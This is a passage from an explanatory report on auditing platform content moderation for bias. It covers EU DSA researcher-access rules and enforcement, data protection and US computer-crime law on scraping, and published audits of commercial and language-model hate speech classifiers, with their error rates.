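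Meta's point matters most for fairness audits because a platform may delete a classifier's score once it has acted on a post. The platform can then seek changes to a request on the valid ground that the score doesn't exist. Running the old classifier again would produce the score, but Meta could call that creating new data. An applicant could prepare by naming fallback data, such as the action taken and the threshold in force, and explaining which part of the research question they would leave unanswered.

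Defining data narrowly, as quantitative datasets, would also exclude documents such as the instructions that human reviewers followed. An auditor needs those instructions because a post may be permitted under one version and banned under the next.

Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Annabell found that these varied a lot. Meta and Google mostly linked to existing datasets and interfaces. TikTok listed mainly numerical measures, while the clothing retailer Zalando had the broadest catalogue, with A/B tests and moderation documents. Researchers can also request data that isn't in a platform's catalogue. If one platform lists its moderation documents, an applicant can at least argue that others probably have similar ones.

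### Enforcement

All the Commission's enforcement on researcher access so far has concerned public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The Commission found that X's terms banned researchers from collecting public data independently, including by scraping, and that its application process created unnecessary barriers for them. The decision also covered X's blue checkmark and advertising archive. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court.

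X also had to propose a remedy. On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan for complying with the rules on transparency and researchers' access (European Commission, 2026, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*). Acceptance of the plan does not show that X has carried it out, so auditors should test X's access procedure before designing a study around it.

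The cases against Meta and TikTok are less advanced. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Meta denied any breach. TikTok said that loosening its data safeguards could conflict with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*).

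The Commission later settled a separate complaint about TikTok's advertising archive but kept the researcher-access case open, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Neither company appears to have received a final decision on researcher access. AliExpress avoided such a decision by making binding commitments in June 2025.

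These cases show that the Commission will punish a platform for obstructing researchers, but they are little help to someone waiting for moderation records. No platform has yet had to comply with a reasoned request, so nobody knows how quickly the Commission would act if one refused.

### What data protection law adds

The delegated act partly addresses TikTok's objection. It states that Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation, which is one of the GDPR's grounds for processing personal data. A platform therefore can't claim to have no legal basis for handing over data sought in a reasoned request. But the passage doesn't cover public data under Article 40(12), the subject of the TikTok case.

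Researchers need their own legal basis. The act accepts a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest, and requires a further justification for sensitive data, such as data about religion. The Romanian and German posts could easily reveal the religion or politics of the people who wrote them, so leaving out usernames wouldn't remove the need for that further justification.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, consulted on a draft of *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* in 2025 and adopted the final version on 17 September 2026. The guidelines have no section on Article 40 of the DSA, and they matter to researchers mainly in two indirect ways.

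In its guidelines, the EDPB says that a platform that identifies a systemic risk will probably have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a formal study of how its processing could harm people. An auditor could ask for this document in an application. The EDPB also tells DSA regulators and data protection authorities to consult each other when a case involves the other's field. The delegated act already lets regulators do this when they assess an application. A thorough impact assessment of the researchers' own should make these consultations quicker.

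### The UK

The UK has no equivalent of Article 40 yet. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Platforms don't have to share data under the Act until ministers make those regulations. In the meantime, British researchers can apply for data under the DSA, but only to study risks in the EU.

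Ofcom has studied the options and concluded that no single mechanism would meet every researcher's needs. A taskforce set up by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, reached a similar view in September 2026. It recommended three routes, as Gardener (2026) reported in *Final report*:

- clearer legal guidance on scraping public data for research in the public interest
- common standards for data donation
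- a new statutory body to accredit researchers and manage secure access to platforms' data

The first two could come sooner because they build on methods researchers already use. They would help with audits of what users see, but scraping can't recover removed posts, and donated records are unlikely to contain classifier scores. Only the third could provide the kind of sample in the Romanian and German example. It might also spare researchers some of the difficulties Article 40 applicants have had, because one specialist body could hold the data securely and deal with every platform.

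The research topic could be a further obstacle. A study of whether a platform misses more illegal hate against one group than against others would easily count as "online safety" research, but a team studying wrongful removals might have to argue that losing lawful posts is a safety matter, unless ministers define "online safety" broadly in the regulations.

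## Legal limits on collecting data and on using sensitive attributes

Until legal rights of access work in practice, most outside auditors have to collect their own data. They scrape public pages (copy them with software), run test accounts, or ask volunteers to install a browser extension that records what a platform shows them. Platforms' terms of service usually forbid scraping and fake accounts. Breaking those terms is unlikely to be a crime in the US, but the platform can close the auditor's accounts or sue.

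### Four separate legal risks

| Area of law | What creates the risk | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Breaking terms the auditor accepted, such as a ban on scraping | The platform |
| Computer crime | Getting past a password or similar barrier without permission | Prosecutors and, in the US, also the platform through a civil suit |
| Copyright | Copying posts, photos or videos | The owner, usually the user who made them |
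| Data protection | Collecting information about identifiable people without a legal basis | Data protection authorities and the people concerned |

An extension that a volunteer installs to copy their whole Facebook feed probably breaks Facebook's terms. It also copies photos from friends who never agreed to take part, and may record what those friends wrote about their health or religion.

The volunteer's consent may not protect an auditor from liability under computer-crime law either. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a US appeals court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook explicitly withdrew permission, even though users had let the company into their accounts.

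Copyright is usually the smallest of the four risks for academics. EU law lets research organisations copy material for computer analysis if they have lawful access to it, and a platform's terms can't override that right. The UK has a similar exception for non-commercial research. American researchers rely on fair use, a more flexible defence that courts apply case by case.

### When breaking the terms is a crime

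The main American computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorised access. For years, researchers feared that creating a fake profile might violate it. Christian Sandvig, who had helped classify algorithm audit designs, challenged the law in 2016 with three other researchers and a journalism organisation.

When the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided *Sandvig v. Barr* in March 2020, only the claims of two computer scientists, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, remained. They planned to post fictitious job listings and job-seeker profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, then check whether the sites' algorithms ranked candidates differently by race or gender.

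Judge John Bates decided that auditors would not commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) by breaching a website's terms of service. These terms are long and often change, and treating every breach as criminal risked "turning each website into its own criminal jurisdiction". Under his reading, visitors break the CFAA only if they bypass an "authentication gate", such as a password check, which auditors don't do when they log in to a test account with a password they created.

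Bates did not decide whether the First Amendment protects such research, or whether a cease-and-desist letter could make further visits unauthorised. The ruling also doesn't cover an auditor who gains access using someone else's business details, because the two researchers had promised not to do that. The law firm ZwillGen (2020) pointed out that courts outside the District of Columbia don't have to follow the decision.

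The Supreme Court took up the same law a year later. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to search a licence-plate database that his department let officers use only for police work. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the Court ruled 6–3 for Van Buren because the CFAA covers people who enter areas of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse information they are allowed to see. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, had argued in the case that terms of service deter people from testing websites for discrimination.

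The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test, but a footnote left open whether a contract can close a gate or only technology can. A term that says "do not use this site for research" limits the user's purpose, so breaking it should not be a crime after Van Buren. The law is less certain when the terms put part of a site off limits altogether but no password protects it. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the next footnote suggests that the test may depend on authentication, which would favour auditors.

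In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites is not enough by itself to justify charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. This reduces the legal risk for auditors, but the department can change its policy without Congress's approval. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime and has no general defence for research.

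### When the platform sues

An auditor whose scraping doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act can still be liable for breach of contract. In 2022, a US appeals court concluded that the data company hiQ probably hadn't violated the Act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it.

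The legal case that comes closest to involving an outside audit is X's lawsuit against the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH). CCDH scraped tweets from ten accounts that Twitter had banned and then reinstated, and reported in February 2023 that the accounts could earn Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising. X sued that July, claiming that CCDH's publications had driven advertisers away, costing it tens of millions of dollars.

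The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH)* in 2024. X's terms banned scraping without consent, but CCDH had accepted them in 2019, and X could recover only losses that CCDH could have foreseen then. Judge Charles Breyer said nobody could have foreseen that Musk would buy the company, bring back banned accounts and lose advertisers over a report about those accounts.

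The losses X claimed also came from what CCDH published. X would have lost nothing if CCDH had scraped the same tweets and published nothing. The law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Court Says Twitter Misused Litigation to Punish Defendants for Their Speech* describes much of the suit as a SLAPP, a lawsuit meant to punish speech.

X appealed. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that judges on the Ninth Circuit appeals court seemed sceptical of X's claims at a hearing in 2026. One questioned the damages claim, and another doubted that a non-profit could be liable for publishing true information. The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December. The digital rights group EFF (2024) had asked it to go further and hold that X can't enforce its scraping ban against public-interest research.

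Breyer's ruling protects auditors less than it seems to, because it depended on the kind of loss X claimed. A platform that could prove scraping had overloaded its servers would have a stronger case. X's November 2024 terms also remove the need to prove losses by setting damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who views more than a million in 24 hours. An auditor who scraped three million posts in a day could therefore owe $45,000. A court might refuse to enforce the clause, but few universities would want to be the first to test it in court.

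A second X case points to a broader defence. In *Order Dismissing Complaint*, another judge in the same district dismissed X's contract and tort claims against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. The judge found that the scraping claims conflicted with federal copyright law because X was in effect trying to control the copying of posts that its users own (Skadden, 2024). The judge left room for claims about fraudulent access to non-public data, damage to servers or users' privacy. Other judges may disagree, so researchers shouldn't treat this reasoning as settled law.

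### No American right of access

Congress doesn't appear to have given researchers a right to platform data or legal immunity (a "safe harbour") for research that follows set rules. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators first proposed in 2021, would have offered both but never passed.

States that try to fill the gap face a constitutional problem. California passed a law in 2022 requiring large platforms to report how they moderate hate speech and other controversial content. The Ninth Circuit blocked parts of it on First Amendment grounds, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A law that only required platforms to give researchers existing data might survive, since it wouldn't make them describe their policies on disputed topics, but platforms would probably challenge it.

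In the EU, the DSA's right to public data is a good defence against a platform's terms, but only for researchers and projects that qualify.

### How platforms have used these powers

Platforms rarely need to go to court to stop researchers from collecting data. In 2020, researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory asked Facebook users to install an extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. Such data is useful for fairness audits because it can show which groups receive an ad. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the project stop, and in August 2021 it disabled the researchers' accounts, which also cut off their access to its official research tools.

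Facebook said that the extension collected data about people who hadn't agreed to it, and that a privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obliged it to act. Its caution followed an incident years earlier, when about 270,000 people installed a researcher's quiz app and, by Facebook's estimate, data on up to 87 million people reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

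But the comparison with the NYU project is weak. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewed the extension's code and found that it didn't collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. The people whose details it collected without consent were mainly advertisers. A senior FTC official wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

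AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, had a harder privacy problem when it studied which posts Instagram favoured. About 1,500 volunteers installed its browser add-on for the study. Early results suggested that photos showing bare skin were more likely to appear in feeds, though Facebook called the research flawed.

In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke Facebook's terms and data protection law, because the feeds volunteers shared included posts by people who hadn't volunteered. AlgorithmWatch said it deleted those people's data as soon as the data reached its server. It still closed the project in July, because it couldn't afford a legal fight with Facebook. Facebook denied threatening to sue.

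Companies can also close their own research tools, as Twitter and Meta did. Twitter's free academic interface had let approved researchers download ten million tweets a month. Musk said bots and scammers were abusing free access, and the replacement for heavy users reportedly started at $42,000 a month. Abuse by bots hardly justifies charging universities that Twitter had already approved, though it is a reason to check who is applying.

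Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which it said covered more content and protected privacy better. Academics and non-profit researchers can apply for it, but most commercial newsrooms can't. Such tools may disappear mid-study, so auditors who rely on them should save whatever data the licence allows.

### Government pressure

Since 2025, some people who study platforms have also had reason to worry about US visa policy. That May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners whom the government considers responsible for censoring Americans. In December, Reuters reported that the State Department had told consular staff to check whether applicants for skilled-worker visas had worked in content moderation or fact-checking.

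Later that month, the department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, including CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, and the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Rubio accused them of pressing American platforms to suppress views they opposed. Ahmed, a permanent US resident, sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

All five were public advocates of stronger moderation or regulation, so these cases don't show that someone comparing a classifier's error rates would lose a visa. Still, an audit that finds that a platform misses hate speech could attract the same accusation. Teams with foreign members in the US should discuss this risk before putting their names on a report.

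### The data that proves bias is the data the law restricts

To find out whether a platform wrongly removes more posts by Muslims, an auditor has to know or estimate which users are Muslim. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals race or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. Sex, age and language are not on the list, so an audit of whether women see fewer job ads raises fewer legal difficulties than an audit of whether gay men do.

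Article 9 of the GDPR also applies to inferred attributes. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that it covers data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation, such as a spouse's name. A list of users' estimated probabilities of being Muslim is therefore likely to count as sensitive data, even if many of the estimates are wrong.

Three exceptions matter most to outside auditors. The first applies when the person gives explicit consent. The second applies when they have clearly made the information public themselves, for instance by stating their religion in an open profile. The third applies when EU or national law permits the processing for scientific research, with safeguards that vary between countries. Consent is the clearest of the three, but it works for audits that recruit volunteers and not for those that scrape a million posts.

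UK law is more permissive. The Data Protection Act 2018 allows organisations to use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor whether groups are treated equally, as long as they don't use it to make decisions about individuals. A platform could probably rely on this to compare its error rates across groups of British users.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally let providers of "high-risk" AI systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias. Annex III of the Act lists most of the uses that count as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The list does not include ordinary moderation or recommendation, so Article 10(5) seldom applied to them. Ad delivery could be different, because the recruitment entry includes systems for placing targeted job ads.

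The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Article 4a also covers providers and deployers of AI systems that aren't high-risk, so a platform can now rely on it to test a hate speech classifier if bias is likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

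The conditions are strict:

- The platform can't do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- It must limit reuse, pseudonymise the data and control who sees it.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
- It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records must explain why it needed sensitive data.

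A platform could meet the first condition by pointing out that swapping identity terms in invented sentences doesn't show which users' real posts the platform removes. The ban on access by others is a bigger obstacle to independent checking. Outside researchers can't use Article 4a to get the data, and it's unclear whether a contracted auditor working on the platform's premises would count as another party. Deleting the labels also makes the test hard to repeat.

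In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies urged that such processing remain "strictly necessary", the National Law Review reported, and the final text uses those words. Article 4a also states that it creates no duty to look for bias in systems that aren't high-risk. Its main effect on platforms may be that a company claiming privacy law prevents it from testing for racial bias in the EU now has to explain why Article 4a doesn't allow the testing.

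Separately, the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR itself as part of a package in November 2025, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). On 21 October 2026, member states agreed on a position that would make it easier to use personal data for training AI, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

These changes were still only planned in mid-November, when Turki (2026) wrote on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page about a study by the European Trade Union Institute. The institute concluded that the proposal would weaken workers' data protection rights. Uber drivers have used GDPR requests for their own data to defend their rights at work, and data donors often get their records the same way. Auditors who plan to rely on such requests should check the final text.

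### Before the study starts

1. **Get ethics approval.** Wilson and Mislove had approval for their kind of research before the court ruled, which helped to show that their plans were real. The application should cover people the study affects without their knowledge, such as the friends in a volunteer's feed.
2. **Take legal advice on the exact method.** A lawyer should read the current terms of each platform and advise on the laws of every country where the team or its participants live. The team should also settle in advance who pays for a defence and who answers a cease-and-desist letter. It should pause collection if one arrives.
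3. **Stay on the right side of access barriers.** Auditors should use only accounts they created, pay any fee the site charges, and never borrow a login. X's complaint against CCDH included a claim that it had used another organisation's password for a data service.
4. **Limit the effect on others.** Wilson and Mislove promised to label their fictitious jobs and applicants as fake and to keep the load on the sites small. A label could change how a platform ranks a post, so an account that only watches and never posts is often the better choice.
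5. **Collect less.** If the question is about ads, the extension should discard everything else on the volunteer's own computer before uploading anything. Group labels belong in a separate file from the posts, linked by random codes, with a fixed deletion date.
6. **Ask data donors for informed consent.** They should know what the study records, who will see it, how to withdraw, and that the platform might suspend their account. Questions about race, religion or sexuality need separate, explicit consent. A donor can't consent for anyone else, so the team needs another legal basis for any data about other people that it keeps.

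## Testing a moderation classifier from outside

Anyone who can send text to a moderation classifier and see the result can audit it for bias. The work has seven steps:

1. Choose the policy to test and write it down. A service that scores rudeness may seem to fail a test of hate speech, because some hate speech is polite and most rudeness isn't hate speech.
2. Collect posts by or about each group, some that break the policy and some that don't, and have people who know the policy label them. Include hard cases such as reclaimed slurs, replies to abuse and insults without slurs.
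3. Write pairs of sentences that differ only in the identity term or the dialect.
4. Send everything in random order, so that an update halfway through affects all groups alike. Save the raw scores as well as the decisions.
5. Turn scores into decisions with a threshold chosen in advance, and explain the choice.
6. Calculate the gaps between groups, with confidence intervals.
7. Send the same texts again a few months later, along with some new ones.

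### What early tests found

Two findings shaped this kind of audit. In 2018, Jigsaw's own researchers reported that Perspective API scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that academic classifiers flagged African American English too often. Jigsaw later ran a public competition to reduce the first problem. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as rare for a commercial provider.

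HateCheck, a 2021 test suite, found that Perspective API had fewer faults than academic models and no consistent bias against particular groups. Perspective still did poorly on reclaimed slurs, negation and counter-speech. But HateCheck tested only two commercial services and didn't cover dialects.

### Five commercial services

The audit of five services by Hartmann and colleagues filled some of these gaps. They sent about five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. The texts came from four existing datasets:

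- Civil Comments, with 50,000 fairly long online comments
- HateXplain, with 14,000 short posts
- the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), with 33,000 posts, many of them implying a stereotype without stating it
- ToxiGen, with 7,800 partly machine-written sentences, mostly without slurs

Each service returns scores for several categories, such as insults and threats, and the categories differ between services. For each dataset, the auditors picked the categories that best matched its labels and used the highest score among them. The table shows the false positive rate followed by the false negative rate, in per cent.

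| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | Unclear |
| Perspective API | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

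Perspective API's false positive rate ranges from 1.2% to 42.3%, depending on the dataset. A service's error rate therefore means little unless the auditor also names the dataset used to measure it.

OpenAI's ToxiGen result is unclear because the published figures are inconsistent. On any test set that is half hateful and half harmless, accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates, so readers can check one against the other. The paper gives error rates of 5.6% and 33.2%, which imply an accuracy of 80.6%, but it reports 70.3%. An earlier version of the audit gives a false positive rate of 33.2% and a false negative rate of 56%, which imply 55.4%.

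For eight groups, the auditors mainly reported pinned AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. They made every group's sample half hateful, so differences in the share of hateful posts couldn't distort it. These are the results on Civil Comments, in per cent, where 50 is no better than chance:

| Group | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian people | 92 | 72 | 70 | 80 | 91 |
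| Black people | 86 | 66 | 58 | 73 | 87 |
| Disabled people | 96 | 45 | 67 | 83 | 95 |
| Jewish people | 91 | 58 | 67 | 77 | 93 |
| Latinx people | 95 | 73 | 64 | 87 | 98 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | 85 | 60 | 60 | 72 | 86 |
| Muslims | 89 | 57 | 63 | 74 | 89 |
| Women | 95 | 61 | 73 | 79 | 94 |

Every service except Google's had its three lowest scores for Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and Muslims. This pattern doesn't hold across datasets. OpenAI's score for LGBTQIA+ people was its lowest on Civil Comments, at 72%, and its highest on HateXplain, at 95%. The group samples also ranged from 130 comments about Latinx people to 6,170 about women, and the group scores have no confidence intervals.

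AUC doesn't show whether a service flags too much or too little. The auditors report that the services tended to over-moderate text about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, and that Google's false positive rate on ToxiGen reached 99% for some groups. Most services missed a lot of hate against disabled people. The services, especially Microsoft's, also tended to miss hate against Asian and Latinx people. But the paper gives few error rates by group, so readers can't tell how large most of these disparities are.

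### Swapping words and reading the mistakes

For the word-swap test, the auditors made 25,738 pairs from simple templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts. One template, "Being ___ is fun", had an average score across the services of 0.42 with "Muslim", 0.36 with "Christian", 0.33 with "white" and 0.21 with "Asian".

Terms for LGBTQIA+ people raised scores at every service, while terms for Latinx people usually lowered them. "Gay" raised the average score by 0.24, but "LGBTQ+" raised it by only 0.05, so an auditor who tested only "LGBTQ+" would have missed most of the problem. The differences were larger in harmless sentences, probably because hateful ones already score near the top of the scale. The auditors had only 31 pairs for disabled people and drew no conclusion about them.

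The swap test and the error rates sometimes gave conflicting results. Google's service did badly on text about Muslims, but swapping in Muslim identity terms didn't raise its scores much. Other words in those texts may have caused the errors. An auditor who ran only one of the two tests would have misjudged either the size of the problem or its cause.

To learn why sentences were misclassified, the auditors hid different words in them and measured how the score changed. This took more than a million queries, including two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective API and Microsoft. They then read 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives in this sample but only 6% of Perspective API's, which suggests that Jigsaw had made progress on the problem it found in 2018. Harmless uses of slurs made up 23% of Perspective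 API's false positives. In the false negatives, cheerful words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the scores.

The auditors ran the error-rate and word-swap tests twice, a few months apart, with consistent results. They note that the audit covered only English text, didn't examine groups defined by more than one trait, such as Black women, and described the services only as they were in 2024. They also couldn't see the training data, so they could identify words that triggered errors but not explain why the models had learned to react to them.

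### Testing a tool in use: Twitch's AutoMod

Scores from a rented moderation service don't show how a platform would act on them. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested AutoMod, which screens chat messages on the live-streaming site Twitch. Of the 43 large platforms they considered, only Reddit and Twitch offered advanced moderation tools and let them post hateful text without exposing users to it. They chose Twitch because AutoMod uses machine learning, has adjustable filters and shows why it flagged a message.

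The team created streaming channels that nobody else watched. One automated account sent messages to the chat, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held back. The team used more than 107,000 comments from four datasets and sent about 300,000 messages in all between December 2024 and January 2025. With AutoMod's discrimination filters at their strictest setting, the results were:

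| Dataset | Hateful messages blocked | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate, written to fool classifiers | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus, from Twitter | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod did no better than chance. The overall figure of 22% depends on the mix of datasets, two of which consist of implicit hate, so it isn't an estimate of how much hate AutoMod catches in ordinary Twitch chat. The SBIC result is more worrying because the team counted only posts that every annotator found offensive, and AutoMod still missed 81% of them.

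Slurs explained much of the pattern. When the team replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had missed, it blocked all of them. Small changes such as misspellings or extra spaces cut the share of offensive terms AutoMod caught from 100% to as little as 4%, though it still recognised most disguised versions of the n-word.

An auditor who tests a deployed tool rather than a rented service sees actual decisions and doesn't have to guess the threshold. The test can also reveal filters that an auditor with access only to the tool's model would miss. Shukla and colleagues found one on Twitch when some of their messages reached neither the chat nor AutoMod's queue. Most of these messages contained slurs, and Twitch had apparently removed them before they reached AutoMod. This filter seems to have caught much of the homophobic and transphobic content that was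 blocked, but very little misogyny.

The third advantage is that the auditor can test the platform against its own rules. Twitch allows sensitive words in an empowering context when the intent is clear. The team had a language model write harmless educational or empowering sentences around 20 sensitive phrases, none of them slurs. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These figures are good evidence that AutoMod doesn't follow this part of Twitch's policy, but they don't apply to harmless chat in general, because the sentences were deliberately difficult.

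The method has drawbacks. Twitch kept banning the test accounts, so the team had to create about 30 of them. Posting hate speech also broke Twitch's terms, and the team relied on the *Sandvig* ruling, which covers only criminal liability under one American law. AutoMod holds messages for the streamer or a moderator to approve, so the audit doesn't show how many harmless messages they later let through.

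Shukla and colleagues see the close match between their findings and those on the five commercial services as support for their method. The support is weaker than it looks because the two audits share two of their four datasets, SBIC and ToxiGen, and a flaw in either dataset would affect both audits.

### Language models as moderators

Companies increasingly offer large language models for moderation. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compares moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models and Perspective API on more than 1.3 million sentences. Of these, 958,500 are hateful sentences built from interchangeable parts: "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, an insult and, usually, a call to exclude or harm the group. The rest are positive or neutral.

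The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. But scores from different systems aren't on the same scale. Mistral's service flagged text that scored above 0.63, while OpenAI's flagged text above about 0.40. A sentence that scored 0.5 on both would count as hate speech for OpenAI but not for Mistral. Comparing average scores can therefore exaggerate or hide disagreements over what to remove.

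The auditors asked each general language model for both a score and a yes-or-no answer. The score at which a model's answer changed to "yes" differed between groups, and for some slurs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer was "yes" at almost any score. An auditor who applies one threshold to such a model's scores may therefore get different results from someone who asks it for a decision.

Comparing groups within one system avoids differences in scale, but auditors still need a policy to interpret the results. OpenAI's moderation service gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.81, and the same sentences about "woke people" 0.42. This gap may be intended, because most hate speech policies protect religion but not being "woke".

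The systems disagreed most on sentences such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored these sentences from 0.86 to nearly 1, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them from 0.02 to 0.14. Either result could be correct, depending on whether the platform bans slurs outright. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the models no definition of hate speech, so their study measures how much the systems disagree, not how often each is wrong. They planned to compare the results with human judgements next, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*. Companies have since replaced most of the models in the study.

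Newer audits give little reason to think language models have solved the older problems. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested general language models and specialised moderation models on reclaimed uses of three slurs. It used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The models scored between −0.10 and 0.30, and nearly all scored below zero on the n-word. They did best on a slur whose reclaimed use has spread among dominant groups. The moderation models weren't reliably better than the general ones.

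The low scores may partly reflect disagreement about reclaimed slurs within the communities concerned. But that doesn't explain why agreement was lower for a word reclaimed by Black communities than for one that many other people now use.

The dialect problem has persisted too. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes an audit in which several language models rated sentences as more toxic when they were written in African American English than in standard American English. Related work found that dialect alone could produce the gap, even when the model had no information about the author's background.

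Information about the speaker can also change a model's decision. Malik, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks Matters*, added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to text and found that some hate speech labels flipped. The flip rate varied by ethnicity and was lower in larger models. This complicates efforts to protect reclaimed slurs by giving classifiers more context, because the speaker information needed to recognise a reclaimed slur can also bias other decisions.

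### A rebuilt video classifier

Auditors can rebuild a published classifier when they can't query the original. Subasi and Chudziak did this with MTikGuard, an academic system that classifies TikTok clips from their images, speech and on-screen text. TikTok doesn't use MTikGuard, so their audit is mainly useful for its method.

They tested three stages: what text the classifier receives, how it represents each clip, and what it decides. The decisions were inconclusive:

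| Language of clip | Permitted clips | Wrongly flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 142 | 9.9% | 6.0–15.9% |
| English | 46 | 8.7% | 3.4–20.3% |
| Not identified | 12 | 16.7% | 4.7–44.8% |

The 16.7% is just two clips out of 12. The audit would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference from English only if this group's actual false positive rate had reached about 45% to 50%, so it can't rule out a serious disparity.

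The evidence was stronger at the earlier stages. Vietnamese needs about 7% more word pieces per character than English, and the text limit cut Vietnamese clips more heavily, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple tests). The auditors could also predict a clip's language from the classifier's internal representation of its text, but not from its representation of the video.

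Neither result shows that the classifier treats Vietnamese speakers unfairly. A classifier needs to process language, so its text features reveal the language of its input, as expected. The text limit is a more useful finding because engineers could easily change it.

### Common mistakes

Old public datasets can make a classifier look better than it is. Amazon's service and Perspective API both had an AUC of 97% on Civil Comments, but no more than 83% on the other three datasets. Jigsaw published Civil Comments, and in *Watching the Watchers*, an earlier version of the five-service audit, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer suspected that Amazon had trained its service on Jigsaw's data. Old datasets also lack recent slang and coded insults. An auditor can reduce both problems by collecting some new posts and keeping them private.

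Auditors often choose thresholds arbitrarily. Many researchers count text as toxic when Perspective API scores it above 0.7, often without saying so or explaining why. The score measures the model's confidence, so a comment that scores 0.9 isn't necessarily worse than one that scores 0.7. Showing the results at several thresholds lets readers see whether a disparity depends on the threshold chosen.

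Test sentences can also be unrepresentative of what people post on a platform. Templates such as "All [group] are great people" allow clean comparisons, but few people write like that. Real posts collected in research datasets can be unrepresentative too. Hartmann and colleagues used HateXplain sentences for their swap test, and 85% of those containing a neutral identity term were labeled hateful. Most real posts that mention women or Muslims aren't hateful, so error rates from such a sample may not apply to a platform.

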